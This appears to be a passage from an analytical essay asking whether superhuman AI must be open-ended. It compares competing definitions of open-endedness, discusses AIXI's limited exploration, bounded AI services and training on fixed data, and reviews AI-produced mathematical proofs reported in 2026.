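A slightly older definition has the same problem, as the researchers who proposed it acknowledge. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) were dissatisfied with earlier attempts that tied open-endedness to a list of properties, such as autonomy and curiosity, and wanted a single elementary property instead. They propose that an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, there is a later time at which it produces something new to that observer.

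Such a process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things, because after any moment at least one more new thing will appear. The definition does not require the observer to learn, which is the main difference from the 2024 definition. Hughes and colleagues present the 2024 definition as an improvement because it excludes white noise.

Sigaud and colleagues give two trivial cases that qualify as open-ended. An agent could set itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, and so on forever. Or it could aim for ever higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it, so each goal is new but the differences soon become negligible. The 2024 novelty condition has the same gap, since it requires a later artifact to be less predictable but doesn't say by how much.

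The paper proposes two remedies. Observers can accept only things that are "interestingly new", which restates the reply about the loss function. Or the process can be required to generate new *kinds* of goal, not just new goals, so that an agent might move on from counting to building. The paper concedes that the new kinds could also be trivial and that further conditions would be needed. Adding levels still leaves open the question of what is interesting.

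### Looking inside the system

Other researchers exclude trivial cases by looking at how a system produces novelty, not how surprising the results are. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) describes a definition by Banzhaf and others that compares the system with a model of it. *Variation* is a new instance of something the model already contains. *Innovation* changes the model, for example by adding a new type of thing, and *transformation* changes the concepts used to write the model. An open-ended system must keep producing innovations and transformations. The coin-flip walk produces only variation, because every position is another whole number.

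Recent work has moved in this direction. The test of "syntactic open-endedness" in *A Matter of Time* (2026) is whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed, finite description can generate. A sentence is enough to describe the walk, so it fails. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) takes up a case close to the walk, in which a short program uses a pseudorandom number generator, a routine whose output looks random but follows a fixed rule. To an observer inside such a process, its states may look new forever. The paper does not count this as open-ended intelligence, nor a program that lists every possible future, since such a program never rejects anything. Open-ended intelligence has to choose one path and build on its choices. (An observer who discovered the generator's rule and its starting value could predict every flip, so under the 2024 definition the same walk would be novel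 to one observer and not to another.)

Cao and Yang see the two approaches as complementary because the 2024 definition describes behavior and theirs describes the internal operation that could produce it. This is partly right, but some systems count as open-ended under one approach and not the other. Stepney points out that many simulations with fixed code, including ordinary agent-based models, cannot be open-ended under the definition by Banzhaf and others, whatever they produce. To qualify, a program would have to be able to change its own underlying model, perhaps by rewriting its code. This requirement excludes the walk, but it also excludes some systems that might surprise people for centuries.

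It also depends on an observer, because somebody has to choose the model. If the model describes a computer in enough detail, anything the computer does is only a new arrangement of 0s and 1s, and so counts as variation. With a coarser model, a new species in a simulated world could count as an innovation. The choice of model therefore matters here in much the same way as the choice of loss does in the 2024 definition.

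### Can anyone measure it?

Neither definition allows a conclusive test. Sigaud and colleagues admit that one would have to wait forever to see whether an agent keeps finding new goals, so they suggest plotting the number of new goals over time and extrapolating. The agent counts as open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even slowly, but not if it flattens to a constant. This is sensible, but AdA would have seemed open-ended if judged only on its first few weeks.

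Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, make the deeper objection that trying to quantify open-endedness "misses the point", because an open-ended system will eventually outgrow any model of its behavior and any measure based on that model. Their evidence comes from eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which strings of symbols act as small programs and can copy one another. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, explain that the analysis started with general measures of evolutionary activity but then needed measures designed for Stringmol to examine innovations that arose in an arms race with parasites.

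Hughes and colleagues disagree. They say that open-endedness is measurable once an observer is chosen, and that experimenters can test it by seeing how well people predict a system's output. They suggest that language models could also act as judges. Their answer is stronger because their observer keeps learning, so it can keep up with a system whose outputs go beyond what any fixed model covers. But the loss doesn't change. If an observer scores Go policies by how often they win, the score will not register that a program has begun to play beautifully unless it also wins more often. So the objection by Stepney and Hickinbotham fails against the observer's predictions but still has some force against the loss.

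Other papers have adopted the 2024 definition anyway. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, argues in an appendix that its training method satisfies the definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) also uses the definition, but places many current systems, such as language models with added memory, on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents. The definition's inequalities only determine whether a system is open-ended, so placing a system on that continuum would require another measure.

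### Learning something useful

The most mathematical alternative so far comes from Zhu and Van Roy. They object that an agent can go on producing novel and learnable artifacts without getting better at anything. (Hughes and colleagues ask whether the observer learns, not whether the agent improves, so this is partly a disagreement about the subject. But improvement is surely what matters if the goal is superhuman AI.)

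They work with *bandits*, simple decision problems named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as pulling one of several levers, and receives a reward that depends on hidden facts about the machine. Their new quantity, the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level, is the smallest amount of information about those hidden facts that an agent needs in order to earn that much on average. In symbols,

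$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the hidden facts, $A$ for the choice of action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its average reward, and $\mathbb{I}$ for the information that the choice carries about the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over time, growing at least in proportion to the time it has spent.

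Most familiar bandits do not qualify. With ten levers, specifying which one to pull never takes more than about 3.3 bits, however long the agent plays. Even infinitely many levers are not enough if their average rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. After a million pulls, the agent has tried at most a million levers, so about 20 bits are enough to specify the best of them.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that meets the definition. It has an endless row of switches, and each switch's hidden value is drawn from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. Only about 16% of the switches have positive values, so the agent has to learn which ones to turn on, and to keep earning more it has to learn about more and more of them. An agent that considers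 only the first thousand switches eventually runs out of useful things to learn. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, tries to turn on far too many at once. An agent succeeds if it starts with a few switches and widens its range at a suitable pace.

This definition improves on novelty and learnability because information counts only if it helps the agent earn more. Still, anyone who finds the coin-flip walk trivial may feel the same about an endless row of switches, where the millionth switch poses the same problem as the first. The agent may also need ever more information for ever smaller improvements. This can happen in a variant where each reward is either 0 or 1, which remains open-ended even though the average reward can never exceed 1. The definition also applies only to bandits whose hidden facts stay the same, so it does not yet cover Go, scientific research or the coin-flip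 walk.

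## Does being superhuman entail being open-ended?

Being superhuman entails being open-ended only with an extra premise, because "superhuman" describes how well a system performs, while "open-ended" describes what it goes on producing. A system could in principle perform better than any human and have nothing new left to produce. The claim that a superhuman system is open-ended by definition is much more plausible if the system's tasks include science and invention, but even then whether it holds depends on who is observing the system.

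### The missing premise

In numbered steps, the argument that Hughes and colleagues make for the definitional claim goes:

1. Human individuals and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
2. By definition, an ASI can do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
3. Therefore, an ASI must be open-ended.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Premise 1 is about how people come to know things, while premise 2 is about how well an ASI does things. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive, though it never went to school. To connect the premises, the argument needs something like this:

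2a. Endless discovery is one of the tasks at which an ASI outperforms all humans.

The argument works with 2a, but 2a assumes most of the conclusion, so anyone who doubts that an ASI must keep discovering things will doubt 2a for the same reason. Still, 2a isn't arbitrary, because science is among the most important things people do, and it would be odd to call a system superhuman if it couldn't do any.

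The lower of the two bars for ASI doesn't establish 2a, because "a wide range of tasks" doesn't mean all of them. A system might outperform everyone at medical diagnosis, translation, tax law and thousands of other tasks without ever discovering anything. Outperforming every human at invention also doesn't require inventing endlessly, because no human invents forever. Thomas Edison obtained 1,093 US patents over about sixty years. A system that produced two thousand equally good inventions in a week and then stopped would have outperformed him, but it would have been open-ended only for that week.

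The higher bar, set by Genewein and colleagues, helps more, because it covers virtually everything people do, including research. But the experts in their illustration work for only ten years. (They also have only the technology of 2010, so if someone has solved their problem since then, an ASI could win just by knowing the answer. That wouldn't help with unsolved problems.)

Genewein and colleagues also consider, but decide not to use, a third bar, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to what it can do. Such a system would have to keep making discoveries for as long as people could, because otherwise adding people would help. Of the three bars, only this one comes close to implying the definitional claim, and only if human invention is itself open-ended.

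### An ideal agent that stops exploring

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a general agent, devised by Marcus Hutter. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how its environment works and what earns reward, and gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. It updates the weights after each observation, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the long run. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence on which AIXI has the highest possible score:

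$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is an agent, $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted total, so AIXI is as good a candidate as any for a system that is superhuman by definition.

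Yet AIXI tries unfamiliar actions only when it expects the information to increase its reward. Genewein and colleagues write that it "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment.

A small example shows why. Suppose an agent has a familiar action that pays 1 per step and a long list of untried ones. An untried action pays nothing the first time, but the trial reveals whether it would pay 2 per step from then on. The agent values each step's reward at 99% of the step before. A successful trial therefore brings an extra 1 on every later step, which is worth

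$$0.99+0.99^2+0.99^3+\cdots=99,$$

while the trial itself costs the 1 that the agent could have earned. Trying an action is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than 1 in 99. If each action on the list looks less promising than the one before, the agent works down the list until the odds fall below that level and then stops for good. There may be a better action further down, but the agent will never find out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) contains a more careful example, in which an ideal agent has to explore early in its life but eventually finds that further exploration isn't worth the reward it would give up.

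Hutter conjectured that AIXI would, on average and in the long run, do as well as possible in every computable environment. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) attributes the problem to discounting. An agent that values the future less than the present soon has to start exploiting what it knows, so it relies heavily on its initial assumptions.

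Other agents can avoid this by exploring forever at ever longer intervals, but one such agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that eventually acts optimally all the time, not just on average, has to stop exploring. So in theory at least, endless exploration isn't a sign of the highest intelligence.

A defender of the definitional claim can reply that exploration depends on what the agent doesn't know, whereas open-endedness depends on what the observer doesn't know. Suppose AIXI's environment rewards new aircraft designs. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so once it knew the laws of physics it wouldn't need to experiment. But it could still keep producing designs that human engineers found surprising and instructive.

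This is a good reply, but it works only where the environment rewards new things. If the best strategy is to press the same button forever, AIXI will do that, and a human observer will soon have nothing left to learn. AIXI is equally intelligent in both kinds of environment. The 2024 definition applies to the artifacts a system actually produces, so the strongest defensible definitional claim is that an ASI *would* be open-ended in the right circumstances.

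AIXI is also incomputable, so nobody can build it. It would derive every consequence of its information, whereas a real Go program has all the rules and still has a lot to discover. A real ASI would be in the same position in mathematics, and could keep finding results it hadn't predicted long after it understood its surroundings. This is a reason to expect real ASIs to keep making discoveries, but it follows from the limits of computers and the difficulty of some problems, not from the meaning of "superhuman".

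### Bounded services and a predictor without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single superintelligent agent. Each service does a bounded task, such as designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power, and then stops. Drexler thinks that enough of these services together could provide whatever people might want from a superintelligent agent.

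No single service has to be open-ended, but each is too narrow to be an ASI. Only the whole collection is general enough, and it includes services that develop new services, so people would keep seeing things they hadn't seen before. A defender of the definitional claim can therefore accept Drexler's proposal. Agents that set their own goals are just one design for an open-ended system, and the 2024 definition doesn't require goals.

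A frozen collection of services is a harder case. Suppose the services already outperform everyone at a wide range of tasks, and the operators switch off the ones that develop new services. The collection still meets the lower bar for ASI, but from then on it does new things only when people make new requests.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building something similar on purpose. Their "Scientist AI" would learn to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. It would have no goals of its own. If such a system could predict the results of experiments better than any scientist, it would be superhuman across a huge range of subjects, but it would still only answer the questions people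 asked it.

The defender replies that a human reading the answers would be surprised by them and learn from them, so the system would be open-ended for that human. But Hughes and colleagues don't allow the observer to intervene in the system, and someone who asks it questions is intervening. The questioner could count as part of the system while somebody else observes, but then some of the open-endedness may come from the questioner. For example, if the questioner only ever asked for tomorrow's weather, the surprises would probably end fairly soon.

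The reply also applies to foundation models, which can look open-ended to people. Hughes and colleagues class these models as not open-ended because they choose a more demanding observer. If surprising a human is enough for the Scientist AI, it should be enough for foundation models, so they would already have the property that an ASI is supposed to need. If it isn't enough, a frozen collection of services could be superhuman without being open-ended. The definitional claim therefore either sets a requirement that is easy to meet or is false, depending on how hard the observer is to surprise.

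A more natural arrangement is for scientists to run new experiments and feed the results back to the AI. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar joint system, in which humans and AI build on each other's knowledge. Such a partnership could well be open-ended, and in practice that may be what matters. But the AI might not be open-ended on its own.

### When people can no longer follow

So far the difficulty has been that an ASI might not surprise people enough. It might also get too far ahead of them.

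Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness an essential property of any ASI, and they say in their abstract that they mean open-endedness for a human observer. Yet average Go players eventually stop learning from AlphaZero, and Hughes and colleagues expect the same of open-ended AI in general. If its artifacts become too complex for people to understand, such a system "would no longer be open-ended for human observers".

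Everyone is in the position of an average Go player relative to a sufficiently advanced ASI, so the claim that any ASI is open-ended for humans would be false of the most superhuman systems. The formal condition makes the problem worse because it applies to every artifact. If an ASI publishes a thousand proofs that mathematicians can follow, and then one that the first thousand don't help them predict, the system fails the condition.

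People could try to predict something easier, such as whether AlphaZero will beat the human champion, but they would soon be right every time, so there would be no novelty. If they try to predict every move, they may never get any better at it, so there would be no learnability. Something in between, such as which openings AlphaZero prefers, may be both surprising and learnable, but the definition of ASI doesn't guarantee that such a middle ground exists.

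Another way to defend the claim is to change the observer. Hughes and colleagues allow AI systems to be observers, and even allow a system to observe itself, as AlphaGo arguably did when it learned from its own games. They suggest that an ASI with a better memory than ours might find itself open-ended after humans had stopped finding it so. This saves the claim but makes it very weak, because if any observer is allowed, a coin and a counter are open-ended too.

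The best reply is that superhuman work doesn't have to be incomprehensible. Following a solution is often easier than finding one, and expert Go players did learn from AlphaGo. An ASI that only just met the lower bar might produce nothing that experts couldn't follow. Even then, it could produce work faster than they could read it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. A mathematician might understand any one of these but would struggle to read them all, let alone remember them.

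Hughes and colleagues respond to the problem by proposing, as part of a minimum specification, that any open-ended system people want to build should be able to help human observers keep understanding it. Their suggestions include using AI to explain how AI works internally, with explanations that keep improving as the system becomes more complex, and building systems whose goal is to teach people.

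This turns a factual claim about ASI into a requirement. A single ASI that humans couldn't understand would refute the claim that any ASI is open-ended for humans. It wouldn't refute the claim that any ASI worth building is open-ended for humans, because that claim is about what people should want, and an incomprehensible ASI would be an example of what to avoid. The word "essential" fits both claims. In the abstract, open-endedness is an essential property of any ASI, while in the introduction, open-ended discovery is essential for helping humanity manage the risks.

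It is easier to argue that people should be able to understand what an ASI produces than that they will be able to, but even the requirement isn't obviously right in every case. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and patients were better off for it. A drug from an ASI could likewise be worth having even if nobody ever understood it, provided it passed its trials. The requirement is more convincing for systems that act on their own, because people can't supervise a system properly if they don't understand what it is doing. Even then, developers may not meet the requirement.

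### What the authors have said since

Since 2024, the paper's authors have mostly argued publicly for other versions of the claim. Rocktäschel (2025), who then led Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, says in the talk abstract *Open-Endedness and World Models* that the pursuit of ASI "requires a shift" from narrow objectives to open-endedness. The same sentence opens *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, a talk abstract from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. "Requires" is as strong as "essential", but here it applies to the pursuit of ASI, so the statement is closer to the training claim.

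Edward Hughes, the paper's first author, also made an argument about AI scientists in a 2025 talk. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), from an investor's newsletter, reports his argument that AI that does science has to innovate, and that automating innovation takes open-endedness. This argument doesn't need premise 2a because it doesn't cover every possible ASI. That makes it a better argument, since a system that never found anything new wouldn't be doing much science. It still doesn't show that the discoveries have to continue forever.

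Hughes also compared open-ended AI to children, whom societies raise safely through education, institutions and norms. He suggested that such AI might be safer embedded in human culture than isolated in a laboratory. This suggestion fits the view that open-endedness is required, since it depends on people and AI continuing to learn from each other.

Rocktäschel has since left DeepMind to co-found Recursive Superintelligence, which makes the speed claim. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that he draws on the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it or use it properly. Recursive wants to break through this barrier by fully automating the scientific method, and Tech.eu says the company is betting on AI that improves itself without human intervention.

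The 2024 position was that people falling behind is a problem for designers to solve, partly because the system would stop being open-ended for those people. By 2026, the same problem was being used as a reason to automate science. These positions are compatible only if the automated scientists also explain their results at a pace people can manage.

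## Can training on a fixed body of data produce superhuman AI?

Training on a fixed body of data could in principle produce superhuman AI. Even Hughes and colleagues claim only that nobody is likely to collect a suitable dataset efficiently in advance, not that such a dataset is impossible. Since 2024, developers have relied less on passively collected text, which partly supports this view. But they have mostly added training in which models practice toward goals that people set, and whether that counts as open-ended is debatable.

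### The case against fixed data

Hughes and colleagues begin from their definition, under which a model trained on fixed data stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of that data, $P$. If the model's outputs are independent samples from $P$, and the loss is the number of bits needed to record each one, then from that point on

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = H(P)\quad\text{for every } T>t,$$

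where $H(P)$, the entropy, is the unpredictability that remains when the distribution is known. No later output is harder to predict than an earlier one, so novelty fails, as it does for the noisy television.

This shows that such a model is not open-ended for such an observer, but it doesn't rule out the model being superhuman. Suppose someone repeatedly picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and writes down the product followed by the primes. One sentence describes this dataset completely, but nobody can work out the primes from a large enough product. A model that learned to do so would be superhuman at factoring, even though the people who produced its data couldn't factor the numbers either. Ordinary training would probably not produce such a model, but the data would not be the reason. AlphaFold is a real example, since it learned mostly from a public archive of protein structures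 that laboratories had worked out by experiment.

A system can surpass the people who collected its data, at least when the data includes answers that they couldn't have worked out from the questions. Nobody has a set of such answers for science in general, and Hughes and colleagues' other arguments are mostly about why one would be hard to make. They call open-endedness an "experiential" process, because a system that keeps surprising and teaching an observer has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what the observer now believes. To learn this skill from a dataset, a system would need many examples of discovery as it happened, but people seldom record the whole process. A published proof, for instance, usually leaves out failed attempts. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that the supply of high-quality text will be exhausted later this decade.

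Genewein and colleagues mention another problem with learning to act from records of other people's actions. Suppose doctors look at X-rays before prescribing but leave the X-rays out of their notes, and a model is trained on those notes. In the notes, a prescription for antibiotics is good evidence of an infection. When the model writes a prescription itself, it may treat that prescription as evidence of an infection too, although nobody has looked at an X-ray. A model that could prescribe and see the results would have a chance to correct this mistake.

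These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't mean that fixed data is insufficient in principle. Suppose an open-ended process produced an ASI, and its developers saved everything it had learned from. They could then train a second system on that fixed dataset. The second system might be worse, since the data would contain corrections for the first system's mistakes rather than its own. But if it were also an ASI, the training claim could be true only of the first.

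### Choosing what to learn from

*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022), which the 2024 position paper draws on, argues more broadly that an AI has to learn what data to learn from. Its main example is a virtual assistant that talks to people and runs errands for them on the web. If the assistant learns only from a fixed set of conversations, it will lack whatever the set leaves out, and it will go out of date as products and events change.

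Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem by itself. An agent can explore a simulator, but exploration only affects which of the simulator's possible situations the agent sees and how often. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat an unchanging simulator as another kind of fixed dataset. An assistant that practises on simulated websites, for example, learns little about kinds of pages the simulator doesn't include.

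Collecting new data from everyday use isn't enough either. Suppose the assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so its new training data contains more of Amazon's pages, and it gets better at shopping there. Eventually it never visits other shops, although they may have better deals. Jiang and colleagues call this the bootstrap problem. In mathematical terms, the system's parameters have reached a value $\theta^*$ for which

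$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\big[\mathcal{L}(Z,\theta)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)$ is the data the system generates with those parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error. The system already fits its own data as well as possible, so retraining on that data doesn't change its parameters.

Their remedy is for the system to look for tasks from which it can learn the most. The next task $m$ should maximize

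$$C(m,\pi)+\alpha_D\sum_i \Delta_D(m,m_i)-\sum_k \alpha_k\,\Delta_G(m,\bar m_k).$$

The first term is how much the current system, $\pi$, could learn from the task. The second rewards tasks that differ from the best ones found so far, and the third penalizes tasks that are too far from a set of examples that people care about. Without the third term, the system might find endless tasks that it could learn from but that weren't useful to anyone. Jiang and colleagues don't offer a specific method for doing this search effectively.

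They do claim that open-ended exploration is necessary, writing that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" such exploration makes it possible. But they define an increasingly general intelligence as a system that keeps getting more general, and such a system obviously needs an endless supply of things to learn. A system would have to meet either definition of ASI only once, and a very large but finite supply might be enough for that. Going out of date is also different from lacking ability. A physicist who spends six months at an Antarctic station without news comes back uninformed, but is no worse at physics.

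### What happened to the plateau forecast

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues forecast that the gains from scaling up foundation models on passive data alone "will soon plateau" before reaching artificial superintelligence. Nobody has tested this cleanly, because developers changed how they train models. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training have started to match and overtake general pre-training in computing power used. These stages often consist of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data.

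Many of these tasks have answers that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, the program checks the answer or runs tests, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Agents can practise in the same way on longer tasks that involve browsing the web or using other software.

Developers also use models to generate training data. A model can spend extra computing time on a problem, trying several approaches and keeping the best answer, and a later model can learn to produce that answer directly. AlphaZero improved at Go in a similar way, by searching for better moves than its network first suggested and then training the network to suggest them. There is some evidence that a model gets worse if developers simply keep training it on its own output, so how they separate good output from bad matters a great deal.

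Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that this is the real shortage. Models can write as much text as anyone wants, so what is running out is independent evidence that the text is true. (They work at Alibaba, and they propose commercial supply networks as a source of such evidence, since it is easy to check whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived.)

On this evidence, Hughes and colleagues were probably right about part of their forecast, that passive data alone would not be the way forward. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling up pre-training alone is not sufficient for human-level AI, let alone ASI, and describe a fairly broad consensus on this. They work for the same company as Hughes and colleagues, so their agreement is not fully independent, but how developers use their computing power is better evidence than anyone's opinion. The change in methods doesn't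 show that the gains from passive data have levelled off, because developers may switch to a method that gives them more for their money even if the old one still works. Genewein and colleagues also think that computing power and model size could in principle grow by a few more orders of magnitude.

It is less clear that the change supports open-endedness. By Jiang and colleagues' standard, a fixed list of problems with a fixed way of checking answers is another static simulator, and a model will stop learning from it once it can solve them all. But by the 2024 definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for expert players, even though the rules of Go and the goal of winning never changed. A model that practises on checkable problems and keeps finding solutions that experts can learn from would then be open-ended too. This makes the training claim more plausible but much weaker, because it then means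 little more than that a superhuman system has to practise as well as read. Most current training falls somewhere between passive reading and endless invention.

### Many human-level copies

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to ASI, which could all operate at once. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data, or find new kinds of algorithms. Large numbers of AI systems could work together, or AI could speed up AI research, including research on itself. Self-improvement looks the most like an open-ended process, though a system could improve itself toward a fixed score and then stop.

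The third pathway, large groups, is the most serious alternative to open-ended training, because no single system in the group has to be better than a person. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together, these give a yearly factor of 11.25, which they round down to 10. If this continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every copy they can run now, more than the number of people alive. The copies could also run faster than people think and share what they learn almost perfectly.

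This pathway looks fairly short by the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. Suppose an ASI must outperform 30,000 experts working for ten years, which is 300,000 expert-years. In principle, 30,000 copies of a human-level AI running at ten times human speed could do the same amount of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast copies would not amount to ASI.

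However, the work may not be so easy to divide. Human organizations benefit both from working in parallel and from having members with different skills. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of AI systems benefit mostly from working in parallel, because their members are often the same general model with different instructions. How a group's intelligence grows with its size, and on which kinds of problems, is still an open question.

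If copying can turn human-level AI into ASI, that step needs no open-ended training. Fixed data might still be insufficient to produce the first human-level system, and Genewein and colleagues believe it is insufficient if developers rely on pre-training alone. But the training claim would lose its main point, that *superhuman* ability requires something more. The definitional claim would be less affected, because a group of copies that could outperform a whole research field might well be open-ended even if none of its training was.

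### The abstraction barrier

A million copies might also share the same limitation. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, hypothesized. Current models learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. They are very good at absorbing and recombining these concepts, but may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. In that case, their superhuman performance would come only from speed and memory.

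Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but the comparison is unfair because no person from that period could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of further work, with new instruments and many experiments, none of which the imaginary model gets. A better test comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom Genewein and colleagues also quote. He asks whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. We know a person could, but Hassabis said in 2025 that AI clearly could not.

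Lerchner also makes the philosophical claim that computation cannot discover basic concepts without an "experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality. The practical worry doesn't depend on this claim, because new scientific concepts have to be tested against the world, and chemical reactions and growing organisms can't always be hurried. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if the barrier is real, AI may need to learn directly from sensor data and by interacting with its surroundings. Hughes and colleagues recommend something similar, but this need would support the case for open-endedness only if the system had to keep forming concepts indefinitely.

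Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AI systems might surpass human level even if the barrier limits each member. This seems right for problems that need more labor, but doubtful for problems that need a new concept. If none of a million copies can form the concept of force, it isn't obvious how dividing the work among them would help.

### The mathematical discoveries of late 2026

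Recent mathematics is a good place to look for exceptions to the barrier, because AI systems have proved results that people had failed to prove for decades. One is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials that take a list of 0s and 1s and give a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if this number varies substantially from list to list, at least one entry in the list has a substantial influence on it. The minimum influence depends on the polynomial's degree but not on the length of the list. Aaronson and Ambainis had already shown that if the conjecture is true, quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about most inputs.

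*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that PSI's research system found a proof by running copies of an Anthropic model that isn't public. The proof is also written out in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that the system analysed known results, proposed new approaches and checked intermediate reasoning. The system had a complete proof on the third day, then improved it twice, and every version passed Lean's checks.

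People therefore supplied the question, the reasons for caring about it and the standard for success. They had also largely guessed the answer. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out quantum speedups that most researchers didn't believe in anyway. The search did involve trying things and building on what worked, and it resembles the exception that Hughes and colleagues allow for foundation models when something external checks the results. But the goal was fixed, and the system's main task was over once it had a proof. The process was like an AI-generating algorithm that stops after producing a machine that passes the Turing test.

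The generalized Riemann hypothesis is a similar case. Bernhard Riemann proposed the original version, which is about where a certain function equals zero, in 1859. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized version. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Again, a person chose the problem, the statement to prove already existed, and a computer could check the proof.

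A third result is harder to describe as filling in a blank. Multiplying two large $n\times n$ grids of numbers takes roughly $n^{\omega}$ steps, and for more than half a century nobody knew the exact value of $\omega$. The ordinary method gives 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that $\omega$ was 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4. People had posed the question, but the answer was certainly new to the many experts who expected a different one.

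It is less certain whether people can learn from such results. According to InternetUA, researchers who earlier proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture are studying the new proof and preparing a shorter account of it for other mathematicians. But in October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settles the unique games conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for much of her career. She found much of the proof unclear, with a lot of name-dropping of earlier work. Reading the Lean code for the Riemann proof at one line per second, without a break, would take about 200 days.

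These discoveries show that a system can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics without choosing its own problems. But the models had presumably also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the discoveries don't establish what training on fixed data can do by itself.

The AI proofs don't settle the question of the abstraction barrier either. Genewein and colleagues mention the Aaronson-Ambainis proof but still classify theorem proving by AI as mostly "exploratory" creativity, which finds new things within an existing framework, rather than "transformative" creativity, which creates a new framework. This classification may be too hasty, because a theorem can belong to an old framework while its proof introduces a new one, as has often happened with hard problems in mathematics. If mathematicians find new concepts in the AI proofs and start to use them elsewhere, that would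 be strong evidence against the barrier, at least in mathematics.

### Choosing what to work on

In all three cases, people chose the problem. An open-ended AI scientist would have to choose its own problems, with much less feedback to learn from. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but it can't check in the same way whether the theorem was worth proving.

Genewein and colleagues point out that feedback is typically sparse when the goal is as broad as general scientific progress, which makes evaluation slow and progress noisy. Hughes and colleagues also worry that an open-ended system with all of mathematics to explore might end up pursuing obscure theorems.

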